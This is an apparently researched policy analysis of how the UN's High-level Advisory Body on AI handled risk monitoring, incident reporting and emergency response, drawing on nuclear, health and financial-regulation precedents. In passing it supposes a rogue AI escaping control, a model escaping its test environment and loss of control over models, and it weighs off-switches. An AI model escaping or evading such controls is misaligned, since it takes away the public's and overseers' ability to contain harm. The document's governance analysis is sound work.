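# Risk monitoring and emergency response in the proposals of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI

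## The Advisory Body and the question it was given

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, for one year from 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. In its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the body listed seven tasks that international governance should carry out. The sixth, Function 6, was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. In its final report nine months later, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body did not recommend an agency but did recommend a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a small office inside the UN and four other measures.

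The group's instructions are part of the background to that choice. They allowed it to design an agency but also required it to respect much of what an agency would disturb.

### From a 2020 proposal to the 2023 launch

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in May 2020, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, a report to member states on internet access, digital rights and related matters. The body's purposes were to promote inclusion and coordination and to help governments that lacked expertise. Its members would be member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups, which might also use it to exchange views on standards. The report's passage on AI contained nothing about incidents or emergencies.

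The Advisory Body that the Secretary-General convened three years later was made up of individuals who spoke for themselves, whereas the 2020 plan had been for governments and organisations to be members. Its findings therefore carry less weight as evidence of what governments would accept. When it later reported that governments had little appetite for a new organisation, it was passing on what it had heard in consultations, not a statement that any government had made or was bound by.

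On 12 June 2023 Guterres gave a press conference, mostly about online disinformation, which the UN transcribed under the title *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. When a reporter asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together on AI, Guterres replied that he would create a high-level advisory body after a summit in September. He added that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Pressed to explain, he said he liked the model because the IAEA is a solid institution built on knowledge and has some regulatory functions, if limited ones. He also said that only member states could create such an agency, "not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

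At the same press conference, Guterres warned that in fast-moving areas any norms states set today would probably be out of date tomorrow. In those areas he preferred to keep developing codes of conduct and other soft law, with binding law for a few red lines such as a ban on autonomous weapons. So he supported an agency but had some doubt about how many fixed rules it could enforce.

He returned to the idea on 18 July, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, at the Council's first debate on the subject. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and offered three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA sends inspectors, ICAO sets safety standards that national authorities apply, and the climate panel reviews published research, so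 governments could agree with Guterres and still want very different kinds of body. He was more definite about the purpose, which included running "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He also acknowledged the difficulties: powerful AI models were already in public hands, AI tools could cross borders and leave very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. He presented the advisory body as a first step.

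At the launch on 26 October, Guterres asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways to use AI for development. These would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that states planned to adopt at a summit in September 2024. His remarks, which the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, did not mention an agency, but the group's written mandate still included one as an option.

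### Members, money and timetable

The 39 members came from 33 countries and were selected from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres chose them from names that member states put forward and from a public call. The mandate provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary". The thirty-ninth member was presumably Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, since he is the only person listed without a country in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

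The same list includes serving officials from the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Kenya, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, two Chinese professors, the head of a Russian university's AI centre, a Franciscan friar, and the director of a digital rights group in Pakistan. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. All served in a personal capacity, so their agreement did not commit their employers or governments.

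A small secretariat in Gill's office supported the work, and donors paid for it. Because the money did not come from member states' dues to the regular UN budget, Guterres could start without first asking governments to approve funding.

The dates below come from a slide presentation by the UN AI Advisory Body, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, and from its press release (2023) on the interim report.

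| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Call for experts, with nominees from 128 countries |
| 26–27 October 2023 | Launch in New York and first meeting, online |
| 7–8 December 2023 | Meeting in New York |
| 21 December 2023 | Interim report |
| 11–13 March 2024 | Meeting in Geneva |
| 31 March 2024 | Deadline for comments on the interim report |
| 28–29 May 2024 | Meeting in Singapore |
| 19 September 2024 | Final report |
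| 22 September 2024 | Heads of state adopt the Global Digital Compact |

The members wrote the interim report in eight weeks. They had more material for the final report: 18 "deep dives" with over 500 expert participants, more than 250 written submissions, a survey of about 350 experts on AI risk, and over 40 consultations and briefings with governments and others. But they published it only three days before heads of state adopted the Compact, so any influence the group had on that text must have come mostly from the interim report and from briefings held while the group was working.

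### What the mandate allowed and what it forbade

The members annexed their one-page terms of reference to the interim report. Under these terms, the first report was to give a high-level analysis of options for international governance. The second "may" contain "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency".

This permission refers to an agency rather than vaguer "arrangements", and it covers the schedule as well as the design, which is a lot of detail for something no intergovernmental body had approved. But "may" left the members free to skip the subject entirely. The second report was also to be based on feedback to the first, so unenthusiastic feedback would have been reason enough to drop the idea.

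The restrictions are worded more firmly. The Body "shall" avoid duplicating forums and processes that already deal with AI, and work through existing platforms and UN entities instead. It "shall" fully respect current UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives in the governance of artificial intelligence".

In 2023 the UN's education and science organisation (UNESCO), its telecommunication agency (ITU), the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe were all working on AI. A new agency with a broad remit would overlap with several of them, but a narrow one might not. According to the final report, many UN entities touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively. An agency that did only what nobody else was doing would meet the condition of avoiding duplication, and global monitoring and emergency response plausibly fits that description. Respect for current UN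 structures is a harder condition to meet, because a new agency is by definition a change to them.

The prerogatives of governments and industry are the main obstacle. To monitor AI risks, outsiders have to learn things that a company or government would normally keep to itself, including the failures that incident reports disclose. In an emergency, a coordinated response could mean restricting or shutting down a system that belongs to someone else. It is hard to design any of this without limiting the freedom of action of governments and companies, unless every part of it is voluntary. The phrase "industry prerogatives" is also odd, because states have sovereign rights under the UN Charter but companies have no equivalent there. The terms of reference do not define industry's prerogatives.

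The restrictions may cover only how the 39 members did their year's work, not what they could recommend at the end of it, since the subject of each of these sentences is "the Body". That is probably the better reading grammatically, but recommendations were the group's main output, and it is not obvious what else respect for prerogatives would apply to.

The members relied on neither restriction when they explained their choice. They wrote in the final report that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had not shown much appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also described their mandate a little differently from the original, writing that it had "included considering" the functions, forms and timelines of an agency. They offered "some reflections" on the matter but did not recommend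 one at that time. The original mandate had made the subject optional, but the members felt they owed an answer, though a much shorter one than the "detailed recommendations" it allowed for.

### Functions and institutions

An institution is an organisation with staff, a budget and legal powers that is responsible for a task, or function. Disease surveillance, for example, is a function, and the institutions that perform it include the World Health Organization, health ministries and laboratories around the world.

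The Advisory Body's interim report separates the functions of AI governance from the institutions that would perform them. The members looked at what eleven existing organisations do, including the IAEA and ICAO, and concluded that none could be copied exactly, because AI has too many uses and interested parties. They then listed functions that "individual institutions or a network of institutions" could perform, without deciding which. They planned to explore institutional forms in the next phase, basing them on the functions.

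They did not entirely separate the two. Elsewhere in the interim report, they wrote that existing institutions were not enough and that new coordination and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure". The headline of the Advisory Body's press release was about "tasks for a potential institution". A reader in December 2023 could reasonably have expected the final report to propose a new institution.

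Starting with functions makes it easier for a group this mixed to agree. An executive and a regulator can agree that somebody should watch for dangerous AI incidents long before they agree on who should do it, with what powers, and who should pay. But a function can then remain on the list without being assigned to anyone. In the final report, the members assigned voluntary incident sharing to the policy dialogue and listed coordinating emergency responses among the things a future agency might do.

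### What each part of the UN can do

Which parts of Function 6 the UN can perform depends on which part of the UN takes them on.

The Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Secretary-General. It can convene experts, publish studies, monitor public information and offer help to governments that want it, but it cannot compel a government or a company to hand anything over.

All 193 member states have one vote each in the General Assembly. It can set up new bodies within the UN, approve the budget and instruct the Secretariat, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are not legally binding on states. In August 2025, it created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to a UN statement. Even changes inside the Secretariat can go through the Assembly. In the Compact, states asked the Secretary-General to submit a proposal to the Assembly for a new office that would absorb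 the technology envoy's office, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's slides. The Assembly can also assign work without providing new money for it. At a UN press conference, a reporter read Guterres the line in which states asked for Secretariat support for the panel and dialogue "within existing resources", and said there were none. Guterres said he had no doubt that funding could be found.

A specialised agency is a separate organisation with its own founding treaty, members, governing body and budget, tied to the UN by an agreement. ICAO, UNESCO and the World Health Organization are examples. States also founded the IAEA by treaty, but it is formally an autonomous organisation with a looser tie to the UN. An agency has the powers its members put in the treaty, which may be strong or almost nil.

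The UN could fairly clearly carry out part of Function 6 without a new treaty. The Secretariat could start scanning for emerging risks now, and the Assembly could open a forum where governments report incidents voluntarily. Compulsory reports, inspections or a right to intervene in an emergency would ordinarily need a treaty, and each state would decide whether to join.

### The main positions

Supporters of a global body argue that AI risks cross borders and that someone should have a standing duty to watch for them and coordinate the response. The Advisory Body recommended starting with a panel, a dialogue and a small office, and considering a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Sceptics of a large UN role would leave most of the work to national governments and smaller groups of states. Others would build on existing UN agencies, each in its own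 field.

Guterres moved from the first position towards the second. In remarks published by the United Nations, he said in September 2024 that he fully supported the final report's recommendations, including the small office.

It is harder to tell how far the 39 members agreed. Both reports carry the same note, which states that the text represents "a majority consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably using "unilateral" to mean "unanimous". They named no dissenters or disputed points in the note, so it is impossible to tell from it whether nearly all of them were content to leave out an agency or a sizeable minority had wanted one.

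## The monitoring, reporting and emergency functions in the 2023 interim report

The seven functions in the interim report run roughly from studying AI to enforcing rules about it. The UN AI Advisory Body ranked them on a chart by institutional "hardness", from Function 1 (softest) to Function 7 (hardest). The report does not define hardness, but the term presumably refers to how much authority and formal organisation a function needs. The chart's labels do not always match the functions in the text.

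| No. | Function in the text | Label on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regularly assess where AI is heading and what it implies | Horizon scanning, building scientific consensus |
| 2 | Make governance efforts around the world compatible and ground them in international norms | Interoperability and alignment with norms |
| 3 | Develop and harmonise standards, safety and risk management frameworks | Mediating standards, safety and risk management frameworks |
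| 4 | Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | Facilitation of development and use, liability regimes, cross-border training and testing |
| 5 | Collaborate on talent, computing power, datasets and public-interest AI | International collaboration on data, compute and talent |
| 6 | Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Reporting and peer review |
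| 7 | Compliance and accountability based on norms | Norm elaboration, compliance and accountability |

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited the report as an example of a wider shift away from the search for a single global body.

### What Function 6 contains

In the first of Function 6's three short paragraphs, the members explained why the world needs it. AI tools can spread across borders almost instantly. AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and AI-enabled cyber tools raise the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. AI with both civilian and military uses can power lethal autonomous weapons. Bots can spread harmful information fast enough to damage markets and public institutions. The members added that they could not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control".

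The interim report concludes, in firm language for a preliminary document, that the world "must" build a global capacity to monitor and report systemic weaknesses and threats to international stability, and to respond to them quickly. Earlier, the report acknowledges that experts did not agree on how to assess AI risks, but it argues from the precautionary principle in environmental policy that this uncertainty did not justify inaction.

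The heading of Function 6 refers to "incidents", but the text refers to systemic vulnerabilities and disruptions to international stability, which is a much higher bar. A faulty system that wrongly cuts off thousands of people's welfare payments is an AI incident in the ordinary sense, but it hardly threatens international stability. The interim report does not specify which scope applies, though each would require a different kind of organisation. One that collects every such failure would mostly need a database and analysts, while one that deals only with threats to international stability would need duty officers, secure contacts in each capital and authority to act within hours.

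The risks the members named also differ in who could report them. A company might report that its model had escaped from a test environment, and a government might report an attack on its power grid. But a government is unlikely to report its own autonomous weapons or disinformation campaigns. The nuclear and health systems that the members gave as examples deal mostly with unintended events, such as accidents and outbreaks, so a reporting state seldom has to admit to a deliberate act.

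### The techno-prudential model

In the second paragraph, the members suggested that a "techno-prudential model", similar to the macro-prudential framework in central banking, might protect global stability from AI risks. They said it would bring together models that countries had developed at home and would have to rest on human rights principles, but they did not explain it further.

The idea had appeared four months earlier in *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), which proposed "technoprudentialism" as the overall aim of AI governance. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, was a member of the Advisory Body. Mustafa Suleyman led the AI company Inflection at the time.

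Macroprudential policy targets systemic risk, which threatens the financial system as a whole. Ordinary bank supervision checks whether each bank is sound, but banks that look sound one by one can still fail together. *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint paper by the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements, defines systemic risk as the risk of a widespread disruption to financial services that seriously harms the rest of the economy. This risk can build up over time, as when lending and asset prices drive each other up. It can also lie in the structure of the system, as when many banks depend on one institution that is too big to fail.

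Regulators make banks build up buffers in good times, so that they can keep lending in bad times. They also restrain the growth of debt and supervise the most important institutions more closely. According to the IMF-FSB-BIS paper, they need four sorts of power to do this:

- to obtain information, including data that nobody has yet collected
- to tighten or loosen requirements as risks change
- to designate particular institutions as systemically important
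- to have the boundary of regulation moved so that it takes in new kinds of firm

Even with these powers, regulators tend to act too late, because the drawbacks of acting are immediate and the benefits uncertain. Many countries therefore give one body a clear mandate and let it decide by majority vote, because requiring unanimity could leave it unable to act.

Some of this carries over to AI fairly easily. If thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices run on the same few models, one fault or attack could affect them all at once. A regulator could designate the developers of those models as systemically important, see their test results and incident records, and hold them to stricter requirements. Buffers are harder to adapt. A bank's capital can absorb almost any kind of loss, because all the losses are in money. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably backup systems and staff who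 can still do the work by hand. Each protects a single service against certain failures, so a regulator could not raise them all by one percentage point when the risks grew, as it can with capital requirements.

Most macroprudential powers are national. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to assess weaknesses and coordinate action, but it cannot compel any of them. The advisory body followed this pattern when it wrote of bringing together nationally developed models. However, it had also written that in many jurisdictions AI governance could amount to self-policing by the companies involved, so there was little to bring together. In 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Financial Stability Board's chair, warned that many jurisdictions still lacked effective procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's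 *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed something stronger, a Geotechnology Stability Board that would prevent or respond to AI crises and deal directly with the large technology companies. They wanted it to have clear authority to take down an extremely dangerous model if someone uploaded one, or to direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board has no comparable power over banks. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a summary published the same month, describes a board that only assesses vulnerabilities, coordinates action and reacts to disruptions. The interim report is closer to the summary, but it does not mention a board.

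Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argues for the model partly by claiming that financial regulators work largely above normal politics, because everyone recognises that financial stability is too important a public good to politicise. This seems too optimistic, since the IMF-FSB-BIS paper describes special arrangements, such as a veto for Germany's central bank, that countries adopted partly to guard against political pressure to delay. Rivalry between the United States and China would make AI more political than bank regulation.

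The comparison with central banking also applies better to monitoring than to emergencies. *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (Bremmer, Artigas et al., 2023), published on the same day as the interim report, compared responding to destabilising AI incidents with what major central banks do in financial crises. Central banks lend money to troubled institutions in a crisis, which is a form of crisis management, and the IMF-FSB-BIS paper treats crisis management as a separate policy from macroprudential regulation. A global AI body would need an equivalent of that money, perhaps engineers, spare computing capacity or a way to get security fixes to everyone quickly, but the members of the Advisory Body did not propose one.

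### Nuclear accident reporting at the IAEA

In the third paragraph of Function 6, the members wrote that reporting frameworks could be inspired by the IAEA's practices for "mutual reassurance on nuclear safety and nuclear security" and by the World Health Organization's disease surveillance.

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, and nuclear security means preventing theft and sabotage. Both are separate from safeguards, the inspections the IAEA carries out to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have these inspections in mind. In Function 6, the advisory body borrowed from the agency's less intrusive work on safety and security.

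Its clearest example of incident reporting is the Early Notification Convention. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The text, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lists the facilities and activities covered, including medical and research uses of radioisotopes and power sources on spacecraft. After such an accident, the state involved must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may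 be physically affected of what happened and when.

An AI version would need its own trigger. Radioactive material crosses borders, and neighbouring countries can measure it with their own instruments. In 1986, Swedish monitors picked up the release from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Foreign governments have no comparable way to detect the theft of an AI model or a failure inside a company's data centre, so these incidents would be easier to conceal. It is also hard to say which states are "physically affected" by a model that anyone can copy. A workable trigger might name particular events, such as the theft of an advanced model or the loss of control over one.

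To report these events, governments would first have to know about them. A nuclear plant needs a licence, and its operator answers to a national regulator, so the government will normally learn of an accident quickly. With AI, the developer usually knows first and may have no duty to tell anyone. An international duty on governments to report would therefore achieve little unless each government also required companies by law to report to it.

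### Disease surveillance at the WHO

The World Health Organization's system is based on its International Health Regulations, which member states rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The regulations are legally binding, and a new version binds every member state that does not object by a deadline. States could not do the same for AI without first creating an organisation with the power to make such regulations.

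National authorities have 48 hours to assess any urgent report of a worrying event from a local health service, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). If the event might be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment through a national focal point, an office that each country designates for this purpose. The amended text published by the Council of the European Union also requires them to report any health measures they have taken in response.

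Authorities use a flow chart, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, to decide what to report. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For anything else, including events with an unknown cause, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must notify the WHO. Under the UK government's protocol, the focal point obtains sign-off from the health department for a disease on the list and notifies the WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. For other events, it first judges the likely international impact with disease experts.

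The WHO can also use reports that do not come from governments. Its staff sift news and other sources, and in an average month, according to PAHO, they identify 35 new events from about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to five rapid risk assessments, ten notices to national focal points and five public announcements.

The comparison with the health regulations is probably the most useful one for AI. The advisory body had written that a complete list of AI risks for all time was "a fool's errand". The health regulations address the same difficulty by combining a short list of known dangers with general questions for unforeseen ones. An AI list might include the theft of a frontier model, and the general questions, about severity, novelty and spread, would need little change.

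The health reporting system has weaknesses that a similar system for AI would share. The 24-hour reporting period starts only once a state has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the warning. A country that reports an outbreak also risks losing trade and tourism, which gives it a reason to wait. Similarly, a government that reports a serious failure at one of its leading AI companies might put that company at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

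The notification duties in the nuclear and health examples get information to the people who need it but do not organise the response. For nuclear accidents, states adopted a separate convention on assistance in 1986. The members therefore had two detailed precedents for reporting incidents but none for emergency response, which was also in their heading. GPD and ECNL (2024), two digital rights organisations, noted more generally that the members had named model institutions without evaluating how they would work for AI.

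The precedents also came after crises: the nuclear convention after Chernobyl, the current health regulations after SARS, and many countries' macroprudential bodies after the 2008 financial crisis. The Advisory Body was asking governments to build something similar for AI before a comparable disaster. There are good reasons to do so, but these precedents are not evidence that governments will.

### How long each task would take

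The members divided the seven functions into 15 subfunctions and gave a possible timeframe for setting up each one. The table below lists the six subfunctions most relevant to monitoring, reporting and emergencies, with the function whose text refers to each.

| Subfunction | What it involves | Time to set up | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Horizon scanning | Report on risks that cross borders and could affect every jurisdiction | 6–12 months | 1 |
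| 3. Risk classification | Rate existing and upcoming models on a scale from no risk to "untenable" | 6–12 months | 1 |
| 12. Norm elaboration | Assess whether binding or non-binding frameworks are necessary, and negotiate them | 24–36 months | 7 |
| 13. Enforcement | Mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability schemes | More than 36 months | 6 |
| 14. Stabilization and response | Maintain a shared emergency capacity, "off-switches" and other stabilising measures | More than 36 months | 6 |
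| 15. Monitoring and verification | Check that AI systems comply with international law | More than 36 months | 7 |

The interim report does not explain how these estimates were made. The differences between them mostly make sense, since a group of experts can write a horizon-scanning report by itself, while the last three tasks need governments to accept duties and pay for a standing organisation. The estimate for risk classification looks optimistic, because someone has to see "upcoming" models before release to rate them, and the advisory body's members complained that commercial secrecy kept information from researchers and governance bodies.

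The estimate of "more than 36 months" has no upper limit. Even a project that started on the day of publication would not have been due before December 2026. A web copy of the UN AI Advisory Body's text omits the "more than" sign, so the open-ended estimate reads as a three-year target.

The timetable also has a large gap. It provides for risk reports and model ratings in the first year, but for an emergency capacity only some time after the third. It includes no simpler arrangement in between, such as a list of contacts in each government or a voluntary reporting channel, though these could be ready in months. The nuclear convention entered into force about six months after the accident. An AI equivalent would probably take longer, because in the nuclear case the IAEA already existed and governments were frightened, but the convention shows that alarmed governments can move faster than the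 timetable implies.

### What the text leaves loose

Function 6 is supposed to include monitoring, but neither of the subfunctions its text refers to does. Horizon scanning, which gives early warning, is part of Function 1, and compliance monitoring is part of Function 7. This split would matter little if one organisation did everything. But the members also allowed for a network of institutions, in which the people who spot a danger could work in a different body from those who respond to it. The members did not describe how one body would alert the other.

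Incident reporting has no row of its own. The closest match is "information sharing mechanisms that respect commercial and national security information", which the interim report puts under enforcement, together with liability and dispute resolution. This placement is odd because companies and governments will be more willing to report problems if doing so does not expose them to legal claims, and a voluntary scheme does not need to wait three years for a liability regime. The enforcement row also contains no inspections or penalties, which most readers would expect there.

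The hardness chart labels Function 6 "reporting and peer review" and ranks it second, after norms and compliance. The label omits monitoring and emergency response. It adds peer review, in which states examine each other's records, although the text of Function 6 does not mention it. Peer review would fit Function 7 better, since the text of that function cites the Universal Periodic Review, the UN's peer review of states' human rights records.

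The "off-switches" are the most drastic measure in the table, but the interim report gives them only one word. They would work best on the systems that are already easiest to control, such as models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off its users. Nobody can do that with a model that people have already downloaded and copied, and the report opens Function 6 by warning that AI tools can spread worldwide at the stroke of a key.

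The Advisory Body also wrote that states or others would "collectively maintain" the emergency measures, but did not say who would decide to use them. If hospitals and banks depended on a model, switching it off could cause the kind of disruption the measures were meant to prevent. A jointly controlled off switch would also be an attractive target for attackers.

The interim report ends with questions for public consultation. They cover what should trigger a "red line" for AI, how to police it, and which structures would best carry out the functions. None covers what counts as an incident, who should report one, or when an incident becomes an emergency.

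### "Binding norms" or "norms"

In its press release of 21 December 2023, the UN AI Advisory Body listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions. The report's heading for Function 7 is "Compliance and accountability based on norms", without "binding". This heading was already in circulation on 23 December 2023 and is unchanged in the later typeset edition, so the members do not appear to have softened the report after publication.

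In the text under the heading, the members wrote cautiously that they could not rule out a need for legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level, and that voluntary norms might also matter, with or without binding ones. They were more definite in an earlier passage on the public interest, where they wrote that self-regulation was not enough and that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently" were needed. The two passages are compatible if governments bind companies at home while the question of binding global rules stays open. The press release blurred this distinction between national and global rules.

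Artigas, one of the co-chairs, took a stronger position in public. In February 2024 she warned that such recommendations must eventually become binding or they would become insignificant, TIME reported. This matters a great deal for Function 6, because the members did not specify whether reporting an AI incident should be compulsory. They cited the nuclear convention and the health regulations only as inspiration, although both impose legal duties to report.

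## The case for a global body that monitors AI risks and responds to emergencies

Supporters of an early start on Function 6 argued that AI incidents cross borders, that some spread faster than governments can negotiate, and that most countries cannot handle them alone. The interim report strengthened their case by estimating that an emergency capacity would take more than three years to set up, which means governments would have to begin before an emergency to have one ready in time.

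### Borders, speed and capacity

Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, told the Advisory Body that an AI system can endanger people in other countries, no matter where its developer built or first deployed it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that a country's own rules may fail to protect its people, because they can use foreign AI products and be harmed by accidents and misuse that occur abroad. Regulators may also see only part of an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a system that a developer trains in one country and deploys in a second, and that causes harm in a third. The authority that can see the problem may then have no power over the developer.

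The 2010 Flash Crash shows how fast automated systems can amplify one another. A single large sell order set off similar trading programs, which briefly erased almost a trillion dollars of market value within fifteen minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Gomez and colleagues expect similar trouble from networks of AI agents. They cite research in which harmful content spread between agents in logarithmic time. Reaching a million agents therefore takes only about twice as many rounds as reaching a thousand, while governments need hours or days to coordinate across borders.

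These examples support preparation more than they support a global body. An organisation that responds by phoning national governments would also have been too late for the Flash Crash. Only automatic measures that everyone had agreed on in advance could stop harm that fast, and companies or national regulators could run those. A global body would be more useful in an incident that unfolds over days or weeks, as the misuse of a stolen model might.

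Apollo Research thought it unlikely that all countries would have robust testing within five years. Kaye (2024), a law professor, pointed out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that Western and Chinese regulators look after their own interests and offer little to people elsewhere. This is probably the best reason to involve the UN in particular, since countries with capable AI institutes can already call one another but have no duty to warn anyone else. Kaye also said that equal participation by all states would be difficult for the UN to achieve when its political bodies were in crisis and its key institutions were short of money.

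### What the 2024 consultation asked for

Three responses from early 2024 dealt with Function 6 in detail. Apollo Research proposed a UN AI Observatory. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, published *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, a summary of a workshop it had held with the Advisory Body and a British research programme. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), written for the digital rights organisations GPD and ECNL, assessed 17 possible models.

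| Response | What to report | Who reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Harms, near misses and incidents | Companies, national databases, researchers, whistleblowers | A UN observatory, which shares it with governments |
| Royal Society workshop | Incidents, once someone has defined them, and perhaps near misses | Companies and whistleblowers, anonymously where necessary | Existing regulators, with a UN body as a hub |
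| Canales and colleagues | Risks, including risks to human rights, in real time | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | A UN monitoring mechanism |

Under Apollo Research's plan, the Observatory would serve as the national database for any country without one. It would collect reports from companies and pass the relevant ones to that country's government. Researchers could earn bounties for reporting dangers, as they do in cybersecurity, and whistleblowers would have a secure channel if governments agreed to it. AI safety institutes and similar national bodies would exchange information over a protected channel. The Observatory would also coordinate interventions, such as quickly taking a system off the market in other regions after it had caused significant harm in one.

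This is the most complete of the three answers. Apollo Research described the remit as "light-touch", which fits a database much better than product withdrawals, and did not explain who would order a withdrawal. Apollo also had an interest in the outcome, since two of the Observatory's three main tasks would have promoted the kind of testing it does.

The workshop's participants, who included academics, campaigners and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, also asked what counts as an AI incident. When a driverless car crashes, for example, transport investigators may already be responsible. The participants found it unclear what reporting to the UN would achieve, and suggested that stronger regulators in fields such as health might do more good than separate AI structures. A UN body could then pass knowledge to response units without leading the response itself.

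Existing regulators can handle an incident that stays within one field. But if the same model gave dangerous advice to patients, bank staff and chemists, the reports would go to several regulators, who might all miss the common cause.

The Royal Society summary does not attribute views to individuals, so it does not show whether the companies or their critics raised these doubts. Wendy Hall, a member of the Advisory Body, chaired the workshop, and at least three other members attended. Among the members who publicly argued for more, Bremmer had proposed his stability board and Artigas had called for recommendations that would eventually become binding.

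AI companies have little reason to report their own failures. The workshop summary contrasts AI with international aviation, where companies have to share information to take part in the market. Participants suggested anonymous channels, and tools that would pool commercially sensitive reports without names. Anonymous reports would help everyone learn from past failures, but they would be much less useful in an emergency, because responders can do little about a lost model without knowing which model it is and which company lost it. The system probably needs a confidential channel where companies identify themselves and give urgent warnings, as well as an anonymous one for sharing lessons.

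Ho and colleagues expected some states to fear that international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries, and thought that security protocols could solve only part of the problem. Incident reports reveal less than inspections do, so this fear should be a smaller obstacle for Function 6 than for an arms control treaty.

Canales and colleagues wanted the UN to begin monitoring risks soon and to build emergency response later. They regrouped the seven functions into four, with risk monitoring at the base and rapid response at the top, alongside enforcement and legal remedies. They wrote that response was just as urgent but needed more agreement first, including on which stabilising measures governments and companies would accept. They rejected the IAEA as a model because it both promotes and polices nuclear energy and because, in their view, it failed to respond to the Fukushima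 disaster in time. They preferred the way ICAO, the civil aviation agency, had handled COVID-19.

The proposed order makes sense for enforcement, since rules must exist before anyone can enforce them. It is less convincing for emergency response, because a body can help countries contain an incident before anyone has settled who pays for the damage, and without the power to punish anyone. If response also takes longest to build, work on it should not start last.

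### Four institutional models from 2023

Five months before the interim report, Ho and ten colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had also started from functions. They listed eight and grouped them into four possible institutions.

| Model | Main work | Precedents | Overlap with Function 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Early warning |
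| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force | Monitoring |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Tools for responding |
| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers, computing power and models for safety research | The physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER | Very little |

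The Governance Organization comes closest to Function 6, because it would monitor what states and developers do. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues warned that more intrusive monitoring would make agreement harder to reach.

But the organisation would check compliance with standards, which falls under Function 7 of the interim report. None of the eight functions is incident reporting or emergency response. This is a serious gap, because a developer can follow every standard and still lose control of a model in a way nobody foresaw.

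The paper comes closest to describing an emergency capacity in its proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative. Ho and colleagues suggested, as one of its more speculative uses, that the Collaborative's AI could repair security weaknesses in critical infrastructure, counteract disinformation campaigns and identify failures in deployed systems. They acknowledged that a system powerful enough to protect against dangerous AI would be exceptionally easy to misuse.

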